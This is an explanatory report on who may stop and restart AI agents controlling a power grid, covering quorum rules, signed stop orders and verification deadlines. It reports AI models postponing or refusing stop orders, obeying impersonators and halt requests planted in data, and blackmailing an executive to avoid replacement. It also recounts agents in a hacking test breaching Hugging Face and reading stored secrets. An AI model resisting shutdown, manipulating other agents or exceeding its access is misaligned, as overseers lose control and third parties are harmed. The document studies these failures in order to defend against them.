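Industrial safety systems are a closer parallel because they use votes to trigger a stop. Engineers write M-out-of-N, or MooN, for a rule that shuts a plant down when at least M of its N sensors indicate danger. Under one-out-of-two (1oo2), either sensor can trigger the shutdown, so the plant rarely misses a real danger but often stops unnecessarily. Under 2oo2, both sensors must indicate danger, which reduces unnecessary stops but makes the plant more likely to miss a real danger. Plants often use 2oo3, which tolerates one faulty sensor whether it misses a danger or raises a false alarm.

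Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of a false alarm. A 1oo2 arrangement misses 0.01% of dangers but has a 2% chance of a false trip. For 2oo3, both figures are 0.03%. Engineers then adjust for common causes, such as a technician miscalibrating every sensor. If 5% of failures have a common cause, all three sensors have a 0.05% chance of failing together, which is more than the 0.03% from coincidence.

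Engineers also decide in advance what happens when a sensor is out for repair, since a two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote must then become either one-out-of-two (1oo2) or two-out-of-two (2oo2). Designers of a shutdown mechanism must make the same decision for when one of three keyholders is away. If the two remaining keyholders each have an independent 90% chance of approving a needed stop, requiring both gives an 81% chance that the stop is ordered, while accepting either gives 99%.

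In a common design that Perez describes, a loss of power or signal drives the plant towards its safe state, so a dead sensor can count as a vote to stop. By contrast, a keyholder who doesn't respond normally counts as a vote to carry on, unless the agents' permission to run lapses when too few keyholders renew it.

### One person to pause, several to restart

The number of keys to require depends on how much harm a wrongful stop and a blocked stop would each do. The figures here assume the five grid keyholders with p = 0.9, a 1% yearly chance of misuse for each key, and one needed stop a year. Moving from one key to two cuts the chance of a wrongful stop by 4.8 percentage points and raises the chance of a blocked one by only 0.045 points. One key is therefore better only if a blocked stop does more than about 107 times as much harm as a wrongful one. A third key is worth requiring only if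 a wrongful stop does more than about eight times as much harm as a blocked one.

Time pressure strengthens the case for one key. With p = 0.6, one key is better than two once a blocked stop does about 63% as much harm as a wrongful one. The inputs are invented, and rarer emergencies would shift the balance back towards two keys, but the comparison shows how much the choice depends on the deadline.

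It also explains why a single quorum for everything is a poor choice. An urgent pause has a short deadline, and an operator can undo a mistaken one. A restart can usually wait. Once a system is off, delaying the deletion of its data costs very little, while a wrongful deletion is permanent. The grid company could set its thresholds accordingly:

| Decision | Who must approve | What a mistake leads to |
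|---|---|---|
| Recommend a stop | Nobody; any employee may do it | A few minutes of the supervisor's time |
| Pause the agents | 1 of 5 | Slower and more expensive scheduling by people |
| Resume after a pause | 2 of 5 | The agents may repeat the fault |
| Shut the agents down | 2 of 5 | Hours of manual work and rebuilding |
| Restart after a shutdown | 3 of 5 | The agents may repeat the fault, with more at stake |
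| Delete the agents' memory and logs | 4 of 5, after a waiting period | Permanent loss, including evidence |

A shutdown can wait for a second key because the first keyholder has already paused the agents.

One resentful keyholder could abuse this scheme by pausing the agents again each time two colleagues resume them. To prevent this, any three of the other four could be allowed to suspend that person's key for a few hours. But three people could also suspend a colleague who was right to pause the agents, so the company should record each suspension and have someone outside the group review it. British railways instead rely on penalties after misuse. According to Perez, the alarm handle in 1933 carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, but passengers could pull it without permission.

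### Who may stop a machine, a train or a refinery

Makers of industrial machinery already separate stopping a machine from restarting it. ISO 13850 requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* explains that the stop must then hold until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and that the reset must not itself restart the machine. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists the permitted controls, which include a palm button, a rope and a foot pedal without an obstructing cover. The standard does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. That exception matters for the grid on a cold evening if no human schedulers are ready to take over.

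Railways let many people stop a train, even though stopping one train affects others. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction to carry detonators, small explosive charges that they clipped to the rail. The person at the obstruction could place one without the signalman's approval, and a driver who heard it explode under the wheels had to stop, even if he doubted the warning was justified.

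California's refinery rule divides authority more finely by letting any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one. The text from the California Department of Industrial Relations also lets every employee, including contractors' staff, refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. The employer must document every recommendation and every shutdown, so there is a record if an operator ignores a warning. Employees can also report hazards anonymously, and the employer has thirty days to answer a written report.

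After an unplanned shutdown, the same rule requires a safety review before highly hazardous materials go back into the process. The review must confirm that the equipment works and that staff have the procedures and training they need. Employees with experience of the process must take part, including one who currently works in the unit. One operator can therefore stop a refinery unit, but restarting it takes a group. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), a proposal to amend the rule, repeats the three powers word for word. SB 966, a bill in the California Legislature's 2025–26 session, would require employers to adopt procedures granting the same powers by April 2027.

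According to Perez, US federal law assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators" and gives other workers only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, a right the Supreme Court upheld in 1980. Some companies go further by agreement and adopt stop-work authority, which lets any employee halt work that looks unsafe. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries* (2022) grew out of such a scheme at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana, which the local union developed with site management. The guide directs readers to legal advice on retaliation by managers, since workers who expect punishment are unlikely to use the power.

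The California division of authority suits the grid because the shift supervisor is always on duty and knows how a stop would affect the rest of the network. Where the supervisor could be unreachable, it would be a mistake to let everyone else only recommend a stop. Perez imagines an agent letting a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. AI law is even less specific about returning a stopped system to service. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that settles who may authorise it.

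### Piper Alpha: platforms that kept pumping

In July 1988 gas condensate leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and exploded. The operators had been trying to restart production equipment and, according to the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), would have had to go and look to know that the pump's safety valve was missing. Pipelines linked Piper to other platforms, including Tartan and Claymore. About twenty minutes after the first explosion the gas line from Tartan burst, followed by other gas lines. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that 61 of the 226 people on board survived. Two members of a rescue boat's crew also died.

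While the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, crews on the Tartan and Claymore platforms could see the fire but kept pumping oil and gas. They had the equipment to stop, but Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* reports that they did not feel empowered to shut down production without instruction from shore. Lord Cullen's public inquiry examined conduct on Tartan and Claymore as well as the leak on Piper Alpha.

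According to the blog moonmetrix, a secondary source, an earlier stop would probably have helped with the oil but not with the gas. Tartan's and Claymore's oil shared a pipeline to shore with Piper's, and oil continued to flow into it for about an hour. The neighbouring platforms could not have released the pressure in the gas lines fast enough to make a real difference.

The crews behaved as if the quorum rule were 2-of-2, with one key on the platform and the other on shore. The first explosion made a stop necessary but also harder to arrange, because it cut communications between the platforms, which delayed the shutdowns, and disabled nearly all of Piper's own emergency systems. Piper's manager also could not have ordered the neighbouring platforms to stop. According to the news site BTW Media, the platforms depended on each other physically while each operator controlled only its own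 shutdown, and they needed explicit, rehearsed rules for a disaster on a neighbouring platform.

Such a rule could have let each platform's manager stop production without anyone else's approval on seeing a fire on a connected platform. The grid company needs a similar rule with its neighbours. An operator in the next region who sees the agents placing trades that make no sense should be able to refuse the trades at once and telephone afterwards.

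### When more keys are worth the delay

The clearest reason to require a second key is to prevent sabotage. Under a 1-of-5 rule, an attacker who steals one key can stop the agents on the coldest evening of the year, and each keyholder the company adds for reliability is another person to rob or deceive. Perez similarly argues that impersonation becomes easier as more people hold the authority to order a stop. Requiring a second key also catches honest mistakes, if the second keyholder looks at the evidence and doesn't simply follow the first.

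Coercion can be used to force a stop or to block one. If a criminal threatens a keyholder's family to force a stop, a 2-of-2 rule means that he must threaten two people at the same time. But if he wants the agents to keep running, the same rule makes his job easier, since one frightened person can block the stop. The threat could even come from the AI system. Perez cites simulated tests in which models facing replacement blackmailed the executive responsible. Adding keyholders while keeping the threshold at two protects against both kinds of coercion. Under 2-of-5, forcing a stop takes two people and blocking one takes four.

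A false stop can also do so much harm that even a pause should require a second person's approval. An agent that controls ventilation in a hospital, or the grid agents when no human scheduler is available, may do more harm by stopping than by continuing for another minute. Putting both keyholders in the same control room is better than waiting for someone at home. If each is reachable and willing with probability 0.99, both will approve 98% of the time, possibly within seconds. But they share a room and an employer, so a fire alarm or a manager's order could prevent both from approving. The company could also let one person throttle the agents but require both keys to stop them, which would limit the damage while the second person decides.

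### Choosing the keyholders

Three of the five grid keyholders work for the grid company. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three keyholders can force a stop or block one, so the company's staff could do either even if the developer and the regulator disagreed. This is a concern because human schedulers cost the company more than the agents do, and the head of operations may have a budget to meet. Under a 2-of-5 rule, blocking a stop would take four keyholders, so the company's staff could not do it alone, but any two of them could still force a stop.

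To prevent one organisation from ordering or blocking a stop alone, each should hold fewer than k keys and fewer than n − k + 1. With five keys and a threshold of three, each can hold at most two. The grid company could give one of its three keys to the operator of the neighbouring grid, which would suffer from a blackout but earns nothing from the agents.

The other keyholders have interests too. A stop may embarrass the developer in front of other customers, and the developer's engineer may also be the person who wrote the faulty code. A regulator's duty officer may fear blame for a blackout more than for an overload that nobody has yet seen. Excluding everyone with an interest would exclude most of the people who understand the system, so choosing people whose interests differ is more practical. An AI monitor could also hold a key, though one built on the same model as the agents may miss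 the same problems they do.

Keyholders at other organisations also need an obligation to respond. Antivirus companies, domain registries and other firms worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. A participant described the group as a coalition of the willing that could not compel anyone, because members would leave. Perez uses the episode to show how fragile voluntary cooperation is. The grid company can put response times in its contracts with the developer and agree them with the regulator beforehand.

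Deputies make each role easier to reach. If a keyholder and a deputy each answer 90% of the time, independently, at least one of them answers 99% of the time, and the chance of reaching a 2-of-3 quorum rises from 97.2% to 99.97%. But twice as many people have a key to misuse, and the yearly chance of a wrongful stop rises from 0.03% to 0.12%. The gateway should count a keyholder and their deputy as one vote. Otherwise two people from one office could meet a quorum meant to require two offices. Deputies also need their own keys, because investigators can't tell from a shared key which person used it.

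Having an approver in a country where it is daytime can make a night-time stop more reliable than adding another deputy who is also asleep. Suppose the company uses a 2-of-3 rule at three in the morning. The shift supervisor is at work and responds with probability 0.99, but the head of operations and the developer's engineer are asleep and each respond with probability 0.6. Two approvals arrive 84% of the time. If the developer instead assigns the role to an engineer in a country where it is daytime, who responds with probability 0.95, two approvals arrive 98% of the time. The engineer abroad must have access to the same readings and speak the control room's language, and the roster has to account for public holidays in both countries and for daylight saving changes that fall on different dates.

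## Make sure a stop order is genuine

When the engineer abroad approves a stop at three in the morning, the gateway receives only a message. Before acting on it, the gateway must check who sent it (authentication) and whether that person may give the order (authorisation). A junior scheduler who logs in properly and orders a shutdown passes authentication but fails authorisation, because junior schedulers may only recommend one. A stranger who poses as the head of operations fails authentication, even though the real head of operations has the authority to order a shutdown.

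### An owner's name on a stranger's account

In the case Perez cites, an agent switched itself off for a stranger because it got authentication wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how this happened. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email, file access and accounts on the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Someone whose requests Ash had already refused changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account's permanent Discord ID hadn't changed.

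The impostor then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation. It inferred from the name and tone that the impostor was its owner and obeyed, even deleting the files that held its memory and settings. Ash could have checked the ID in both channels but checked it in only one.

The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help only on services that have such IDs. Their setup also went against the software makers' advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels. Several of the researchers had tried the impersonation and failed before it worked. The case therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

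A false stop order can also come from another agent. In a separate test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow an online rulebook that the researcher could edit, then added a "security test day" on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half of the rulebook's instructions at first, but complied after the researcher reworded them. Ash sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email to try to get Flux to shut down.

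### A signed order, step by step

A digital signature identifies the sender by a calculation that only the keyholder can perform, rather than by a display name. Each keyholder keeps a private key on their own device, and the gateway stores the matching public key.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows how the two work together. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Software condenses the order into a short number called a digest, say 4. To sign, the engineer's phone raises 4 to the power 7 (16,384), divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. To check, the gateway raises 16 to the power 3 (4,096), divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the digest. If an attacker changes "pause the test agents" to "pause all agents", the digest changes, perhaps to 5, and the signature no longer matches. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can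 work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factorise in a practical amount of time.

On the grid, a signed order would go through these steps:

1. Before any emergency, the company records each keyholder's public key in the gateway, along with the orders that person may give.
2. The engineer's phone writes the order. It contains the action (pause), the target (the live scheduling agents), the time (03:02:10) and a nonce, a long random number that the phone never uses again.
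3. The phone signs all of this as one block, so nobody can attach the signature to a different order.
4. The gateway checks the signature against the stored public key.
5. It rejects the order if the time is too old or the nonce is already in its log.
6. It looks up whether this keyholder may order this action on this system, and counts the approval towards the quorum.
7. It carries out the order and keeps the signed message as a record of who gave it.

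Step 5 prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could record a genuine pause order during a drill and send it again on the coldest evening of the year, and the signature would still be valid. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a working version of this check for coding agents' requests to use tools. The checking program allows a window of 30 seconds by default. It saves each nonce to disk before accepting the request, so a restart doesn't erase the log, and it refuses any request signed before the program started running. Each request also carries a written explanation, which the program shows to human reviewers but never uses to decide whether to allow the request.

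Those settings reject doubtful requests, which suits an agent asking to do something but would block some necessary stop orders. An engineer could not stop the agents at all from a phone whose clock is 40 seconds slow, and a gateway that restarted at 03:02:11 would reject an order signed a second earlier. The grid company could accept stop orders up to five minutes old, provided the log goes back at least that far, and have the gateway give the reason for each rejection so that the engineer can correct the problem and sign again.

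A stop order should also specify which agents it applies to. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes tying each request to one short-lived session so that nobody can reuse it in another. Tying a stop order to its target in a similar way would prevent someone from using an order meant for the test agents against the live ones. But an order that names a single session would miss any sub-agents, and would miss the agent itself if the program had restarted under a new session number. An emergency order should therefore name the whole group of agents, whatever sessions they are running in.

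If the engineer leaves her phone in a taxi, the company deletes her public key from the gateway, which then rejects every order from that phone. The power to delete keys is also dangerous, because someone who deleted all five would block every stop order. Each keyholder could be allowed to delete their own key, while deleting a colleague's would take the same three approvals as suspending it. The gateway could also block any deletion that would leave fewer than two working keys until the company has enrolled a replacement.

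### What models do with a signed request

Many agents have no gateway of this kind. A stop request reaches them as text, in the same stream as the files and messages they are working on, and the model has to decide whether to obey it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such requests when the model can have the signature checked.

The researchers took the record of an agent's work on a task, cut it off at some point, inserted a stop request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone or refuse. It could also ask a separate controller to check the signature before choosing one of these, but it didn't have to. Every request was genuine. For each one, the controller created a new key and signed the request's text together with the task's identifier and the time. The model's instructions already contained a short code derived from the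 public key.

The tests covered seven models and 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). The six kinds of request were a plain instruction to stop, a manager's emergency halt, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the budget was nearly spent. Each request appeared at ten positions in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

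A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused to stop or kept issuing task commands. This happened in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. In some other tests the models gave empty or garbled replies and neither stopped nor continued the work, so they stopped in 96.8%, 96.7% and 90.3% of tests respectively.

Non-compliance varied widely around the averages. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any source, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the production-incident requests on that source but only 2.3% of the cancellations. Its rate there also fell from 21.6% for requests in the first tenth of the record to 2.9% for those in the last, mostly because it dismissed fewer of the later requests as suspicious.

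Earlier runs used the same six requests as plain text, with no signature and no way to check them. In those runs, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Fable 5, whose rate with the check was 0%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the check, because the earlier runs counted every reply that ignored the request as non-compliant, even if it contained no further work. The stop rate is a fairer measure because both sets of runs counted stops. The table gives the stop rate for Terminal-Bench 2, along with the results of a test in which stopping was the wrong response.

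| Model | Stopped, check available | Stopped, no check | Stopped on a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

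Six of the seven models stopped more often when a check was available. DeepSeek stopped less often, and a fifth of its replies with the check neither stopped nor continued the work, so it may have had trouble with the required format.

It isn't clear that the check itself made the difference. The signed requests also carried a line describing them as a "signed operator directive", which the plain ones lacked and a forger could easily copy. GPT-5.6-Sol obtained a confirmed signature in only 6.9% of its Terminal-Bench 2 tests but stopped in nearly all of them. Biyani and colleagues report no results for forged requests where a check was available, so it is unclear how well the check would keep impostors out.

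### Requests planted in the agent's data

For the last column of the table, the researchers hid the manager's emergency halt request in data that the agent read during its task, such as spreadsheets, code files and database results. The agent had no way to verify the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of the 32 planted requests and Qwen on none. Gemini is therefore easy to stop for impostors as well as operators, and Qwen is hard to stop for both. The researchers conclude that agents unable to verify a request's source can avoid obeying impostors only by becoming more prone to ignoring operators, and vice versa.

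The results for this one wording are less bleak. When the manager's order to halt arrived in the ordinary way, also without a signature, Fable 5 stopped 96% of the time, but it stopped for only one of the 32 planted copies. A model can apparently tell a lot about whether an order is genuine from where it appears. But Fable 5 did much worse with other wordings, and failed to stop for 70% of the budget warnings. The test used 32 planted requests per model, 20 of them in code files, which is enough to distinguish Gemini from Qwen but not Kimi from Fable 5.

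### Why some models carried on after the check

A valid signature shows who sent a stop order, but the model still has to put the order ahead of its task. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the controller had confirmed the signature, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". It also treated one budget warning as a reason to apply its fix before the money ran out.

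Some of the apparent defiance probably came from misunderstanding the commands. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model accepted the order and asked for no extra time, but chose "postpone" instead of "stop". In another 25.8% it openly put the task first, and in 20.7% it called the request suspicious. These percentages are of all non-compliant responses, whether or not the model had checked the signature.

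A second language model assigned the reasons by reading what each model had written, but what a model writes may not be what caused its behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The tests also replayed recorded histories with task commands blocked, so "stopped" means that the model gave the stop command, and no running process had to end. Two other models judged that the transcripts from the two benchmarks were almost certainly tests, but that the SWE-chat transcripts looked about as real as genuine use. Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in real use.

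### Should the agent check the order, or a controller?

An agent that checks stop orders has some protection against planted ones. The gateway can't reject text hidden in a spreadsheet, because that text never passes through it. If the agent stops whenever it reads a convincing request, an attacker can use such text to stop it. The agent's program also has the most direct record of which transactions are half finished, so an agent that accepts the order can help close them. On a customer's laptop, there may be no separate controller to do the job.

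But a check by the agent leaves the final decision with the model. Suppose the grid company runs ten agents and each has an independent 3.6% chance of carrying on after a stop order, the average on Terminal-Bench 2. The chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.964¹⁰, or about 31%. Even an agent that agrees to stop may be unable to. When another researcher in the Discord study pressed Ash to leave the server, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. Shapira and colleagues explain that it had no mechanism to halt its own processing.

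A controller outside the agent can enforce the stop whatever the model decides. It can be a short, conventional program that engineers inspect line by line, and nobody can persuade it to make an exception. But it may interrupt the agent halfway through a transaction, and it gives attackers one obvious target.

For the grid, it makes sense for the controller to check and enforce the order and for the agent only to cooperate. Once the gateway accepts a pause, it immediately refuses new instructions and gives the agents 30 seconds to record their open transactions. Their credentials then stop working, even if they haven't finished. If there is evidence that the agents are evading controls, the company should skip the 30 seconds, because during that time the agents can still reach the trading platform without going through the gateway.

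If a stop request reaches an agent by any other route, the agent should forward it to the control room and keep working. A genuine warning that arrives this way will take longer to have an effect, because a person has to read it first. If the agent fails to forward it, the keyholders can still order a stop, because their orders go straight to the gateway.

### Triton: an attack on the shutdown system

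When the controller is outside the agent, an attacker can send a false stop order or disable the stop channel so that genuine orders do nothing. Signatures protect only against false orders. The Triton malware that reached the Saudi plant's safety controllers shows how someone might try to disable the channel.

According to the US Department of Justice, the attackers designed Triton to make the plant's safety systems run unsafely while appearing to work normally. The FBI describes malware that altered the controllers' built-in software while it was running in memory. Had it worked, operators could have relied on an emergency shutdown that no longer functioned. Instead, it caused a fault that set off two automatic emergency shutdowns. Fortune (2022) reported that an indictment made public in March 2022 accuses Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute linked to Russia's defence ministry.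 The Justice Department says the group later researched similar refineries owned by an American company and tried unsuccessfully to break into that company's computers.

An attacker who altered the gateway's program could make it verify a valid signature, report success and leave the agents running. The attacker could also interfere without changing the program. Moving the gateway's clock forward by an hour would make every genuine order look out of date, and replacing a stored public key with the attacker's own would let the attacker sign orders as a keyholder. A flood of false orders could delay the genuine one while the gateway checked them all.

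One defence is to make any change to the controller easy to notice. The controllers that Triton attacked have a physical key switch with a "PROGRAM" position for changing their software. A security advisory reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever the switch is in that position. The grid company could fit a similar switch to its gateway and keep the key in a locked cabinet. It could also take the time from two independent clocks and give the keyholders a separate line that outsiders cannot flood.

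### When nobody can sign

A company may keep its private keys in a central signing service, which signs a stop order once the keyholder has logged in. This makes the keys harder to lose and easier to cancel. But if the service is down, nobody can produce a valid order. An overload that makes a stop necessary may also cut power to the service.

Perez recommends redundant channels for stopping AI agents, and the grid company has several options. Keyholders could carry keys on small devices that sign without a network, although someone would still have to get the signed order to the gateway. The control room could keep a few pre-signed pause orders in a safe, each valid once within the month. The control room's wired switch needs no signature because the locked door and the people in the room guard against unauthorised use. A thief who opened the safe or got into the room could cause a wrongful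 pause, so each backup should sound an alarm when someone uses it.

An attacker might also disable the signing service to make staff use a weaker backup, so the backups should only be able to pause the agents. Resuming, restarting and changing the list of keys would still require full signatures.

The gateway also has to distinguish between an order that fails a check and one it cannot finish checking. If the signature is wrong, the order is forged or damaged, and the gateway should reject it even in an emergency. If the signature is correct but the key has just expired, or the gateway cannot reach the list of cancelled keys, it could accept a pause order and sound an alarm, but refuse a restart order. An engineer who forgot to renew her key could then still pause the agents, but a thief with a recently cancelled key might be able to pause them too.

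If a restart requires signatures, an outage of the signing service can prolong a stop. An attacker who causes a pause and then disables the service could leave the region on manual scheduling for days. The company therefore needs a slower way to restart without the service. For example, three keyholders could come to the control room, show identification to staff who know them, and sign a paper record before an engineer reopens the gateway by hand.

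## Verify the alarm in the time available, then confirm the stop

A broken meter can lead a keyholder to sign a stop order in good faith when the line isn't overloaded. The signature proves only who sent the order. Checking for an overload takes time, and if there is one, the agents do damage in the meantime. Stopping them at once avoids that damage but wastes money if the meter was wrong.

### When to check before stopping

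Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, h the harm per hour if it is, t the number of hours a check takes, and F the cost of a false stop. Checking first costs h·t if the alarm is real and nothing if it is false, so the average cost is p·h·t. Stopping first costs F if the alarm is false, an average of (1 − p)·F. Staff should therefore check first only if

$$p \cdot h \cdot t < (1-p) \cdot F$$

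Suppose one grid alarm in ten is real, a check takes half an hour, and a false shutdown costs $2 million in manual work and rebuilding. Shutting down before checking then costs an average of 0.9 × $2 million, or $1.8 million, per alarm. If a real fault does $10 million of harm an hour, checking first costs an average of 0.1 × $10 million × 0.5, or $0.5 million, so staff should check first. If the harm exceeds $36 million an hour, they should shut down first, because checking first then costs more than $1.8 million. At $100 million an hour, for example, it costs $5 million.

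A cheap pause is better than either. If pausing the agents for the half-hour costs $50,000, an unnecessary pause costs $45,000 on average, far less than the $0.5 million or the $5 million. In both cases the company should pause the agents first and do the check during the pause. A check is worth doing beforehand only if it takes under 2.7 minutes at $10 million an hour, or under 16 seconds at $100 million. If no human schedulers are ready to take over, though, a pause may cost as much as a shutdown, and the original comparison applies again.

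The company can estimate p from its record of past alarms or from the accuracy of its monitor. Suppose the agents go wrong in one hour out of 10,000, a little less than once a year. The monitor catches 90% of these faults and raises a false alarm in one normal hour out of a thousand. Over 10,000 hours it produces 0.9 true alarms and 10 false ones on average, so p is about 8%. If a second monitor, equally accurate but with independent errors, also raises the alarm, p rises to nearly 99%; if it doesn't, p falls to about 1%. The company can therefore learn more from a quick check of a separate monitor than from a long study of the first one.

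The rule assumes that the check is perfect. Suppose the check wrongly clears one real danger in five, and the harm continues for ten more hours before anyone notices. At $10 million an hour, this adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 × $10 million, or $2 million, to the cost of checking first. The total is then $2.5 million, compared with $1.8 million for stopping first, so stopping first is better as long as the longer investigation after the stop doesn't make the same mistake.

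The rule also assumes that a stop ends all the harm at once. A delay alone doesn't change the comparison, because if a shutdown takes eight minutes to work, a real fault does those eight minutes of damage whether or not staff check first. But if stopping prevents only 30% of the harm, then at $100 million an hour, stopping half an hour sooner saves $1.5 million on average instead of $5 million, and checking first is slightly better.

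Harm may also grow while staff are checking. If damage starts at $10 million an hour and the rate doubles every five minutes, half an hour of checking allows about $52 million of damage, compared with $5 million at a constant rate. On the grid, most of the damage may come at once when an overloaded line fails, so the time left before the overload matters more than an hourly average.

### Seven stages, each with a deadline

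The grid company could divide its response into stages, each with a question for staff to answer, and decide in advance what happens if they don't answer it in time.

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Time limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alert | Has a reading or instruction crossed a limit? | Line meters and traffic through the gateway | 3 minutes | The missing reading triggers the alert |
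| First check | Is there clear proof of a false alarm? | A second meter that the agents can't alter | 2 minutes | Pause |
| Pause | Have the agents stopped acting? | Replies from all thirty stations, refused logins on the trading platform | About 9 minutes, including approval | Telephone the silent stations and disconnect the agents' servers |
| Fuller investigation | What went wrong, and what else did the agents do? | Protected logs and the trading platform's own records | 30 minutes | Ask the keyholders to approve a shutdown, and stay paused meanwhile |
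| Shutdown | Have the programs ended, with their records saved? | The cloud company's list of running programs, copied logs | 1 hour | Disconnect the servers |
| Confirmation | Is anything still active? | Searches for copies, jobs and working credentials | 3 days | Treat the stop as incomplete |
| Restart | Has someone fixed the cause and tested the repair? | Test results and an independent review | None | The agents stay off |

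The first three stages take just over 14 minutes, and the line reaches its 500 MW limit after 15 minutes. If a fault could do $10 million of harm an hour, there is time for the two-minute check before the pause. At $100 million an hour, the gateway should pause the agents automatically, and the check should come afterwards.

The deadlines work only if the person doing the check can't extend them. Otherwise a supervisor who is nearly sure the meter is broken can keep asking for another two minutes. If the investigation shows the alarm was false, the keyholders can approve a resumption under the threshold already set for it.

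### The OpenAI and Hugging Face timeline

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how far apart in time detection, containment and attribution (finding out who is responsible) can be. The timeline below, in UTC, combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and its later reconstruction.

| Date | Event | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to a test of hacking skills and advise that the test need not stop. | Detection |
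| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator rights over a software store. It takes the store offline, revokes the agents' credentials and brings a rebuilt store online. | Detection and partial containment |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. | Restart |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. The last action that Hugging Face could recover is from 14:14 on 13 July. | Detection and containment by Hugging Face, at times it has not published |
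| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source. | Public warning |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems. | Detection |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs. | Containment |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations. | Attribution |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reports the model family shut down, then finds and stops another version. | Further containment |

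On 27 June the alert was correct and staff identified its source. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so activity that looked like hacking may have seemed normal. Knowing that a test caused the activity was not enough to decide whether the test should continue.

Hugging Face contained the attack by closing the routes the attacker had used, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials, none of which required knowing the attacker's identity. The investigation was harder because it involved more than 17,000 recorded events, most of them failed attempts. Safeguards on commercial AI models also blocked analysis of the attack commands because they didn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

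OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about a separate attack on its own systems, and nothing at first linked it to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found an OpenAI server's name in its evidence, which helped confirm the link.

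Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert on 19 July and the first move to stop the runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account. A half-hour limit on checking would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read those secrets, according to OpenAI's timeline.

These response times come from OpenAI's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the AI evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research, focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover OpenAI's investigation or the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems.

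Secondary accounts give different dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) dates the breach of Hugging Face to 19 July, the day of OpenAI's internal alert. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' earlier activity on another company's systems.

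### OpenAI's 30-minute check

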